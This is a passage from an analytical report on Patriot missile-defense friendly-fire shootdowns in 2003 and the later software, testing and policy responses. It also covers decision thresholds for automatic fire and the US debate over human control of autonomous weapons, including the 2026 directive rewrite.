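The Army carried out part of this. According to Hawley's 2017 account, it accepted that the system can be wrong and added oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. Instructors also began teaching trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. This training addresses automation bias most directly, because it teaches crews to check the data, as Alpha Battery's officers did.

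But in the same paper Hawley described automatic mode, in the present tense, as mostly all-or-none. The Army seems to have added checks around the engagement logic without giving operators many new ways to influence it.

In December 2004, the U.S. Army listed two other improvements: software that better identified, classified and matched tracks, and satellite radio connecting the battalion's coordination center with the higher headquarters that identify targets and authorize shots. The radio would have done little for the battery that shot down the Tornado, because that battery's communication problem was with its own battalion. It might have helped near Karbala, where the battalion lacked information that others had, but only if someone had used the radio in the few seconds available.

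### Post-Deployment Build 6

The main software fix was Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), an update for batteries already in service. Hawley wrote in 2007 that it was meant to correct many of the deficiencies blamed for the shootdowns.

The Army also used the PDB-6 test to try out a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, modeled loosely on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The Army wanted a larger team with a better view of the airspace to make the decision to fire, because two people in a van were no longer enough. The test had to show that the center improved the crew's picture of the airspace and that the team could still decide in time.

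Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the test and found that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". These conditions included dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which assesses weapons tests independently of the services, gave a milder public account in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, a chapter of its fiscal 2007 report. The chapter described Patriot's performance against cruise missiles and aircraft as mixed and did not mention fratricides. It reported that Patriot worked much better with other air defense systems than in 2002, though some problems remained.

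The test could not reproduce the F/A-18 shootdown near Karbala, in which two batteries and a command center had reinforced each other's mistake. The Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time.

The simulator also did not model IFF, and DOT&E's 2006 chapter under the same title recommended upgrading it to do so. Without simulated IFF replies, a crew may fire at more friendly aircraft than it would in combat. But the dropped and mismatched tracks that Hawley describes do not depend on IFF, so its absence is not enough to dismiss the finding. The finding would be much easier to judge with a count of the fratricides and of the friendly flights that the crews handled correctly.

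Hawley complained that the request to release PDB-6 to units mostly ignored the human problems. In 2007 Hawley still expected the Fire Coordination Center to be among the changes. DOT&E's descriptions of later Patriot versions do not mention it, so it is unclear whether the Army kept it.

### Training that changed in content but not much in length

The Defense Science Board also wanted training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley). The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the courses or unit training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

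DOT&E also found problems with operator training after each of the next three software versions, in its reports for fiscal 2010, 2013 and 2017.

| Software | Test period | Finding about the crews | Gap in the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | August 2006 to early 2007 | Some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard | Simulation of only one battery at a time |
| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | The system's complexity exceeded operators' capabilities and training | No phase for working with other systems |
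| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements | No robust test with other systems |
| PDB-8 | October 2016 to November 2017 | Training was still inadequate for complex engagements | No large joint exercise with many kinds of aircraft |

The new training may still have helped despite these findings. The software was becoming more complicated, so crews could have improved and still fallen short. The PDB-7 crews were also unusually inexperienced, because the Army had transferred many of the unit's best operators to deploying units before the test. But an army that transfers experienced operators this way will sometimes send inexperienced crews to war too.

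Patriot hit all five of its targets in the PDB-8 flight tests, which is good evidence that the interceptors work but little evidence of how vigilant crews are. In both 2013 and 2017, DOT&E asked the Army to use a longer launch window and not tell crews when targets would be launched.

### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to fix Mode 4, which had performed badly in Iraq, and to add protections for friendly aircraft, such as safe return corridors. Its members were briefed on Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, in February 2004. One aim of PDB-8, which the Army finished testing almost fourteen years after that briefing, was to improve Mode 5 capability.

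DOT&E's public summaries do not report how often friendly aircraft gave a valid Mode 5 reply in those tests. Even a much more reliable radio exchange would solve only part of the problem. In the earlier example, about one friendly aircraft in ten gave no valid answer. If Mode 5 raised the chances of receiving the question and of returning the reply from 98% to 99.9% each, and changed nothing else, about one aircraft in sixteen would still give no valid answer. Mode 5 also would not have helped the Tornado if its transponder had lost power.

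The two British fixes addressed that problem more directly. The IFF check after takeoff detects a transponder that is not working at the start of a mission, and a cockpit warning that covers every kind of failure alerts the crew if the transponder fails later.

In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence wrote that both changes were "currently being implemented", but it gave no completion date or test results. The case for the changes therefore depends on how they work. That case is fairly persuasive for losses like the Tornado's but not for the F/A-18's.

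### MEADS, the replacement that never arrived

The Defense Science Board said a Patriot battery in 2003 could be "very much alone". The planned remedy was the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which the United States was developing with Germany and Italy. Each MEADS battery would have close links to other air defenses and three radars able to scan in every direction. The Army planned to add MEADS parts to Patriot gradually and complete the change by about 2015.

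DOT&E's 2005 chapter on the program describes a network of separate parts that units could combine as needed, with better connections to sensors in the air and at sea. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked a wider view of the airspace, which such a network might have provided.

The board warned that the transition would be challenging and advised keeping Patriot strong in the meantime. That was good advice, because the Pentagon decided not to field MEADS and ended its part in the design and development phase in 2013. In flight tests, MEADS destroyed a cruise missile in November 2012 and later, according to DOT&E, both a ballistic missile and a full-scale aircraft in one test. These tests showed that MEADS could shoot down a target, but they did not show that its network would have stopped a crew from firing at friendly aircraft.

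### IBCS and the shared picture

The Army pursued the same goal through the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). According to the chapter *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* in DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, IBCS connects Patriot radars and launchers, Sentinel air-surveillance radars and operations centers on one network. Soldiers in an operations center can direct sensors and engagements across the network instead of relying on one battery's radar.

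A second radar helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example, about nine alarms were true and 41 were false, so 18% were correct. Suppose the crew acts only if a second radar agrees, and this radar confirms 95% of the real missiles.

If the second radar repeats 5% of the false alarms, about 80% of the remaining alarms are correct. If both radars suffer from the same interference and the second repeats half of the false alarms, only 29% are correct. By combining different types of radar, IBCS could reduce the number of false alarms that the second radar repeats. But if its software matches tracks badly, it could also spread a wrong label to every operations center at once.

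IBCS has advanced faster than the public evidence about it. Judson (2023) reported in *Northrop's battle command system for Poland primes production pump* that in March 2023 the manufacturer was sending relays to Poland, its first customer, and preparing for full-rate production for the US Army. That month, DOT&E completed a classified report on the system's operational test.

In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E still urged the Army to correct the deficiencies from that test and demonstrate the corrections. DOT&E also reported that a further test campaign in November 2023 took place almost entirely in simulation. The campaign was meant to help assess a new radar for the network, the Lower-Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), but DOT&E judged it inadequate because the radar models were immature and the Army had not accredited them.

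Live testing followed in December 2024. Shephard's *US Army advances with the integration of PAC-3 MSE, LTAMDS and IBCS* describes two flight tests in New Mexico that combined IBCS, the new radar and Patriot's latest interceptor. The Army announced that the radar detected, tracked and classified stand-ins for a short-range ballistic missile and a low-flying cruise missile. The system must classify such threats correctly, but the 2003 errors involved friendly aircraft and false tracks.

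The Army planned a dedicated follow-on test of IBCS for spring 2025, partly to check whether it had fixed earlier deficiencies. It was also considering sending some of the equipment overseas that year, and DOT&E warned that this might delay the test. Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* describes IBCS as in service in Poland and still being introduced to US forces.

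Official sources say little about machine learning in these changes. Hawley said in 2007 that developers had looked to artificial intelligence, and to ways of recognizing aircraft without relying on their transponders, as technical fixes for unreliable classification, but he complained that the basic problem remained. DOT&E's public descriptions of PDB-8 and IBCS do not mention machine learning in classification.

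### Whether the old errors still occur

In January 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software. They were most common when a test departed from its script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. Hawley did not give the number of incidents or the software versions involved.

Most of the PDB-8 test came after that statement. The new software was supposed to reduce false tracks and improve identification, so the test could show whether things had improved. DOT&E concluded in its fiscal 2018 report that PDB-8 was at least as effective as PDB-7. It also noted long-standing shortfalls in training and new problems in how operators and equipment worked together.

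That verdict could hold whether the number of false tracks had fallen sharply or stayed the same. Its baseline was PDB-7, which had done better than its own predecessor against some threats and worse against others. The later reports therefore do not refute Hawley. They independently support the criticism of training up to 2017, but do not confirm that crews or software were still misidentifying friendly aircraft.

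Two gaps in testing make this harder to settle. In 2005 DOT&E recommended testing Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the conditions most like those over Iraq. That recommendation was still open in 2017, as was one for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile. The Army had obtained a target for the flight test through the Navy by 2006 but lost it to a higher-priority project. The exercises are more important for preventing fratricide, because the flight test would not show how often the software misclassifies a jet as an anti-radiation missile.

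It is also unclear from public sources whether the Army addressed the RAF inquiry's first criticism. The Army said in 2004 that it had improved classification, but it did not say whether it had narrowed the broad criteria that the Tornado met.

More recent results are even scarcer. DOT&E lists only the title of a December 2023 report on the next version, PDB-8.1. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate Patriot chapter among its Army programs.

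Even full access to the test results might not settle the matter, because wrongful shootdowns are rare. If each friendly flight has a chance p of ending in one, the number of flights without a shootdown needed to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence is about

n ≈ 3 / p

In 2003, Patriot shot down about 1 in 20,500 friendly flights. Showing that it had become safer would take roughly 61,000 friendly flights without a shootdown, about 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole air campaign. Only simulation could provide that many flights, and its results would depend on how well it modeled the faulty transponders, radar interference and surprised crews of 2003.

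## Deciding when an automatic mode may be switched on

A commander who turns on an automatic mode agrees in advance to shots that nobody will approve individually. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm an incoming missile would do if nobody fired at it, and on how often the software would fire at friendly aircraft.

### The case for automatic fire

Hawley, a persistent critic of Patriot's automatic mode, still sees a clear need for it in a saturation attack, when large numbers of ballistic missiles arrive together. Cruise missiles can create the same need. If twelve of them attack a ship at 300 m/s, a crew that needs nine seconds per decision has time to approve shots at only five, based on the earlier time budget.

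Suppose each shot succeeds 90% of the time, and each missile that gets through has a one-in-four chance of killing 28 people. If the crew approves every shot, an average of 7.5 missiles get through and about 53 people die. In automatic mode, 1.2 get through and about eight people die. The software would have to shoot down 22 two-seat jets during the raid to cancel that advantage.

The usual example of the danger of leaving an automatic mode off is the frigate USS Stark. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship fired nothing in its defense. The captain said its Phalanx gun was in manual mode, but the Navy's investigation found that it was on standby. The gun would not have fired by itself in either state.

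The attack on USS Stark is good evidence that many people can die when defenses go unused, but weaker evidence that an automatic gun would have saved the sailors who died. The crew had tracked the jet and did not expect an attack by Iraq, which the United States was not fighting. On frigates of this class, the gun sits toward the stern and the superstructure blocks its fire forward. The missiles came from ahead on the port side, so the gun might never have had a clear shot. Less than fourteen months later, the crew of USS Vincennes, determined not to be caught the same way, shot down an Iranian airliner.

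### The case against

The raid in the example lasts about a minute, but the mode may stay on for weeks. The software can fire at a friendly aircraft on any of those days, even if the raid never comes. In 2003, Patriot had nine incoming missiles to engage in 30 days.

An enemy could also cause friendly fire deliberately. In a letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded autonomous weapons into hitting allies or local civilians, so that host countries close their bases and airspace to US forces. The letter cites no such attack, but an enemy who learned to produce convincing false missile tracks could do damage without firing a missile, and automatic fire would remove the person who might doubt them.

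Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for automation that still needs people at critical moments but doesn't keep them busy enough to be ready. Patriot's automatic mode falls in this middle ground because it fails often enough to need a crew, but not often enough to keep the crew alert.

### A threshold for firing

How sure should someone be that a track is a missile before firing? Let p be the probability that the track is a missile, F the number of deaths from hitting a friendly aircraft, and H the number of deaths from letting a missile through. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target with probability k, whether the target is a missile or a friendly aircraft.

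If nobody fires, the expected number of deaths is p × H. If somebody fires, it is

p × (1 − k) × H + (1 − p) × k × F

Firing is better when the second number is smaller. The terms in k cancel, which leaves

p > F / (F + H)

The 1991 missile strike on the barracks at Dhahran killed 28 soldiers, which gives one value for H, the harm a missile can do. The strike is not evidence about whether crews should hold fire, because a software fault kept Patriot from stopping that missile.

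| Possible friendly target | Harm if a missile gets through | Firing saves lives on average above |
|---|---|---|
| Jet with two aircrew (F = 2) | 28 deaths, as at Dhahran | 7% |
| Jet with two aircrew (F = 2) | 3 deaths, the crew of one Patriot control station | 40% |
| Airliner with 290 people (F = 290) | 28 deaths, as at Dhahran | 91% |

The low threshold in the first row is uncomfortable because it means that firing can save lives on average even when more than nine in ten tracks are friendly jets. At the hypothetical error rate of 1 in 1,000 sorties, 18% of missile alarms in 2003 would have been correct, which is enough to justify firing if each missile threatened a full barracks.

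But most missiles don't threaten a full barracks. If only one in ten would hit a full barracks and the rest would land in the desert, H falls to 2.8 and the threshold rises to 42%, so 18% is no longer enough.

The Tornado case looks worse still. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radar, which is unmanned, so three deaths is a generous estimate of the direct harm. That estimate gives a threshold of 40%, but in the earlier example only about 2% of such alarms would have been correct. Losing the radar would also have left others unprotected. If that added a one in ten chance of another Dhahran, H would rise to 5.8 and the threshold would fall to 26%, still far above 2%.

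All of this assumes that interceptors hit both kinds of target equally often. If they hit 90% of jets but only 60% of missiles, the threshold in the first row rises from 7% to about 10%, and the one in the second row from 40% to 50%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares firing now with never firing, but a crew can often wait. Suppose a few more seconds would reveal a friendly aircraft with probability c, and would make it too late to stop a real missile with probability w. Waiting is better than firing at once when

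(1 − p) × c × F > p × w × H

With p at 18%, c at 80%, F at 2 and H at 28, waiting is better if it loses fewer than 26% of the real missiles. So an alarm's probability of being correct can be well above the 7% threshold without justifying an immediate shot. If 68% of alarms are correct, waiting is better only if it loses fewer than about 3% of the real missiles.

If a second layer of defense would stop four out of five missiles that the first lets through, H falls from 28 to 5.6 and the threshold rises from 7% to 26%. Shelters and early warning also raise the threshold, because they reduce the number of people a missile would kill.

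Interceptors can also hurt people on the ground. On March 9, 2026, an explosion over a neighborhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair conclude with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the area. They believe its explosion caused most of the damage.

They worked out the interceptor's path from a video that shows it flying low and disappearing behind a building, with a flash 1.3 seconds later. The damage covered several streets, but there was no crater, and fragments hit another house about 120 meters farther along the same path. Nobody had shown any debris from an Iranian drone.

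The reason the interceptor was there is less certain. Lewis and colleagues think the battery most likely fired two interceptors at one target and the second malfunctioned. They also consider that the battery may have fired at a low-flying drone, an explanation the Bahraini authorities later adopted, or at a false radar return. They do not discuss the battery's engagement mode, so the incident is evidence about the danger of launching over a city but not about automatic fire.

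That danger can be large compared with the threat. By their estimate, the older type of Patriot interceptor carries around 50 kg of explosive, and the warhead of an Iranian Shahed drone weighs 50 kg. Shooting at such a drone just above the rooftops might replace one explosion with another of similar size.

If each launch kills G people on the ground on average, whatever the target, the threshold becomes

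p > (F + G / k) / (F + H)

When G is 0.2 and k is 80%, the threshold rises only from 7% to 7.5% for the missile aimed at the barracks, but from 40% to 45% for the missile aimed at a control station.

A shot at a false track with no aircraft nearby may kill nobody, but it mainly wastes an interceptor. The battery whose screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once in 2003 would have used 30 interceptors if it had fired two at each. A full battery of the 1987 type had 32, so a battery that size would have had only two left if a real missile had followed.

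Shooting down a friendly aircraft also affects more than the people aboard. Pilots who fear a battery may avoid the area it protects or fire on its radar, as happened near Najaf. Commanders may withdraw the crews' authority to fire, as the Air Force did after the F/A-18 loss. If each friendly shootdown creates a 10% chance that a missile later kills 28 people because the batteries could not respond, F rises from 2 to 4.8 and the threshold against the barracks missile doubles to 15%.

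The formula also counts every death equally. Many people think killing an ally is worse than failing to stop an enemy's missile, and the law does not allow a lower average death toll to justify trading airline passengers' lives for soldiers' lives. Both objections weigh against firing, so they strengthen the case for holding fire when the formula already favors it, as in the Tornado case. The formula is therefore most useful for showing that a reason to fire is bad.

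### From one shot to a standing mode

An automatic mode does not estimate F or H for each track. The commander has to estimate them for everything that might cross the radar while the mode is on. Let M be the number of missiles expected in that period, u the share of them that would get through only because a crew approving shots by hand was too slow, and N the number of friendly aircraft that automatic fire would destroy but a crew would have spared. The mode saves lives on average if

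M × u × H > N × F

M rises mostly during raids, while N grows with every hour of friendly flying, which favors short periods of automatic fire. Suppose that in 2003 crews had switched on automatic fire only for ten minutes around each of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged. It would have been on for 90 minutes of a 720-hour air campaign, or 0.2% of the time. Even if automatic fire had caused both shootdowns, and the risk had been the same in every hour, the expected number of shootdowns would have fallen from two to 0.004.

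That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that crews know when a missile is coming. Near Karbala, the tactical director readied the launchers because of a false missile report. A crew that turns on automatic fire whenever its own radar shows a missile gets no protection from false tracks. The warning has to come from a source that does not share the radar's errors, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a launch.

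A ship may get no warning of sea-skimming missiles before they cross the horizon, so its captain has a stronger reason to keep automatic fire ready for longer. Because automatic fire applies only in a small area, the captain also has a better chance of keeping friendly aircraft out of it.

### Questions for the commander

These estimates lead to five questions, which the Karbala engagement illustrates.

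| Question | Automatic fire is easier to justify if | Near Karbala, April 2, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats? | It covers only weapons that come too fast, or in too large numbers, for a person to approve each shot | It covered ballistic missiles, but the software could give a jet that label |
| Which airspace? | Friendly aircraft stay out of the area where the software may fire | Navy jets were crossing the area on their way back to a carrier |
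| How many friends? | Few friendly flights take place for each expected missile | The coalition flew more than 4,500 sorties for each missile engaged in the war |
| How long? | It is on for minutes, after a warning from another sensor | It had been on for days, with launchers on standby |
| What returns control to the crew? | A time limit or a known fault ends it, even if everyone is busy | No published account mentions such a limit |

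Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles in practice limits it to tracks that the software classifies as ballistic missiles. A commander therefore needs to know how often the software misclassifies other objects as ballistic missiles. The Army has not published that rate, even for 2003.

People are most likely to neglect the last question, because nothing reminds them during a quiet hour that the mode is on. Crews should switch off automatic fire when a raid ends. They should also switch it off when an IFF interrogator fails or a data link is lost, since either makes friendly aircraft look more like threats. The crew of USS Gettysburg did not know that its IFF equipment was failing, so the IFF rule works only if somebody tests the equipment. A report of false tracks from another unit is also a reason to switch off automatic fire. If the warning from Jordan had reached the batteries in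 Kuwait, crews following such a rule would have known how to respond.

A battery should also return to semi-automatic mode instead of relying on launcher standby, which failed near Karbala.

### Hawley's three requirements

Hawley argues that a military can use such systems prudently only if its users accept that the systems can be wrong, build trust in them gradually through experience, and do so separately for each kind of situation. For example, a crew that has seen Patriot handle ballistic missiles over an empty desert has learned little about how it behaves under a busy flight path.

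Users also need expertise, which comes from hands-on practice with hard cases. Hawley warns that crews who learn only drills become "brittle" in the same sense as the software and can handle little beyond what they have rehearsed.

The remaining condition is that engineers can revise the requirements and design during development as they learn how people use the system. The waterfall method rarely allows this.

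A commander in the field can check the crew's trust and expertise but cannot change what the developers built. If the mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement, the commander can compensate only by restricting its use to emptier airspace and shorter periods.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot's automatic mode is autonomous and its semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous.

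The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt from that review if they target only equipment and defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks.

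*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) cites Aegis and Patriot as examples of systems with several levels of autonomy. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, lists aircraft among the objects that an exempt system may target. An aircraft counts as equipment even though people fly in it, so the exemption covers automatic fire at crewed aircraft like those Patriot hit by mistake in 2003.

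The exemption applies only to the senior review. Exempt systems still have to pass realistic testing, and commanders may not use them outside the exempt roles without specific approval. The display must also clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. That rule seems to be a response to the tactical director's mistake near Karbala.

The Department of Defense calls a system operator-supervised if its design lets people stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether Patriot's automatic mode meets that definition depends partly on the override time. It probably does at 30 seconds, but if the override time is zero and the target is already in range, a person can act only after launch, which left less than ten seconds on April 2.

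A 2023 policy change fits poorly with the threshold formula because it loosens the requirements in a case where the formula is strictest. Scharre points out that the military may now, without senior approval, put a supervised system such as Aegis on a ship with no crew, and that this part of the exemption does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. If nobody is aboard, H is zero and the threshold is 100%, so saving lives cannot justify any risk of shooting down a friendly jet unless losing the ship would endanger people elsewhere.

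The directive requires limits on time and area that match the commander's intentions, but leaves the numbers to the commander. It does not specify how long an automatic mode may stay on, or how many friendly aircraft may be nearby when a commander turns it on. Hawley cites a stricter law, passed by Congress in the late 1980s, that barred work on strategic defenses that could fire without an "affirmative human decision" at ballistic missiles early in their flight. Its wording does not cover Patriot, which intercepts missiles near the end of their flight.

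### The 2026 rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Gallego. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise gives the deadline as early September. Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unclear from public sources, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 rules.

Gallego asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including when it follows a computer's targeting recommendation. That question applies to both the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of starting over.

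Meanwhile, a Senate committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The military would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a central file of failures and near misses.

Those last two provisions would address gaps in the Patriot record. The data recorders in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 were not working, and Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire is public mainly because a reporter found people willing to describe it. The bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check these weapons, although Liang notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House version was less specific, and in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain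 whether the Senate's language would become law.

### When a person has to decide

Even senior officers have misread the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who wrongly said in 2021 that policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement.

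Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the omission was deliberate. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, says it requires an informed human decision before the use of force, but not one for each target. With Phalanx, a commander authorizes the gun's use, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can handle. Both decisions are acts of human judgment, even if nobody approves each shot.

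On this reading, whether an engagement is morally and legally acceptable depends mostly on the decision to switch on an automatic mode, so that decision has to be deliberate. Near Karbala, the tactical director enabled automatic fire without intending to, so the engagement fails even the more permissive standard.

Bode and Watts want a stricter standard. They call human control of air defenses "meaningless", partly because the systems act so fast and partly because each new automated function has left people less to control. They also fear that decades of use have created an unspoken norm. If militaries treat a person passively watching a Patriot screen as adequate control, diplomats may accept the same for newer weapons.

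Bode and Watts propose that international law require operators to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the system's choice. They add that training is necessary but will not be enough, and that operators are now unintentionally "set up to fail".

Horowitz reports the US government's objection that the phrase "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. For example, someone who fires a radar-guided missile at a distant aircraft cannot follow every step after launch. This is a fair objection to the phrase, but it does not address the complaint that Patriot crews had neither the information nor the training to judge what they were shooting at.

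Mass raids are a more serious problem for Bode and Watts. If an operator must be able to question each target, a ship facing twelve missiles at once may have to let some through. Their evidence also comes largely from failures. The four systems they examined in detail had all shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, so these cases are useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often human control works.

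The Tornado shootdown best supports their position. A person very probably approved the shot, which by Horowitz's account of the policy would count as human judgment if the decision was informed. Yet the decision met none of the three conditions, because the crew did not know how broad the missile criteria were, could not see the wider airspace, and had learned to trust the system.

Bode and Watts differ from Horowitz mainly on timing, since they want control at the moment of each attack and he accepts judgment exercised earlier. For air defense, the most workable approach is to apply the three conditions before the mode is switched on. A commander can check in advance whether the crew knows the software's weaknesses and has a current picture of friendly traffic. Automatic fire during a short raid can still reflect human judgment if the crew has both, but if it lacks either, asking it to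 approve each shot will add little.

### What carries over to AI-based weapons

Recent writers disagree about how relevant this history is to weapons that use machine learning. Hawley thinks it is very relevant, because the hardest problems involve the people and organizations around a system, and better technology does not remove those problems. He complains that developers of newer systems tend to dismiss the older ones as irrelevant.

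Horowitz is more optimistic and considers each type of mission separately. He imagines a missile that uses computer vision to find an enemy aircraft where radio links do not work, an uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers, and an autonomous tank. The tank is the hardest case because its targets and surroundings would vary so much. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. The 2003 war suggests a qualification, because the sky over Iraq was clean in the sense that it held few kinds of object, but it also held many friendly aircraft.

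Such weapons are still less independent than the debate can make them sound. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, though Russia has come closest. It also reports that software for recognizing targets or helping with navigation is already routine in Ukraine.

The comparison with Patriot fails for at least three reasons. First, a defense that holds fire may lose the people it protects, whereas an attacking drone that holds fire usually loses only an opportunity. If letting a target escape leads to 0.1 deaths on average, and a mistake would kill two friendly soldiers, the threshold for attacking is 95% instead of 7%. The case for automatic air defense therefore gives little support to automatic attack.

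Supervision also differs. Patriot and Aegis crews have a few seconds in which they can abort an interceptor in flight, but nobody could recall Horowitz's imagined missile after launch. People would have to make all their judgments before launch, when they know least about what the missile will encounter.

Finally, people can read Patriot's classification rules, so the RAF inquiry could say that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and engineers could narrow them. A neural network has no list of criteria that people can read. Scharre connects this problem to a new requirement in the 2023 directive for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. He also points to a rule requiring a new senior review when a change to an approved weapon's algorithms takes it beyond what officials approved. That rule matters more for software that developers retrain often,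 because a crew's experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.
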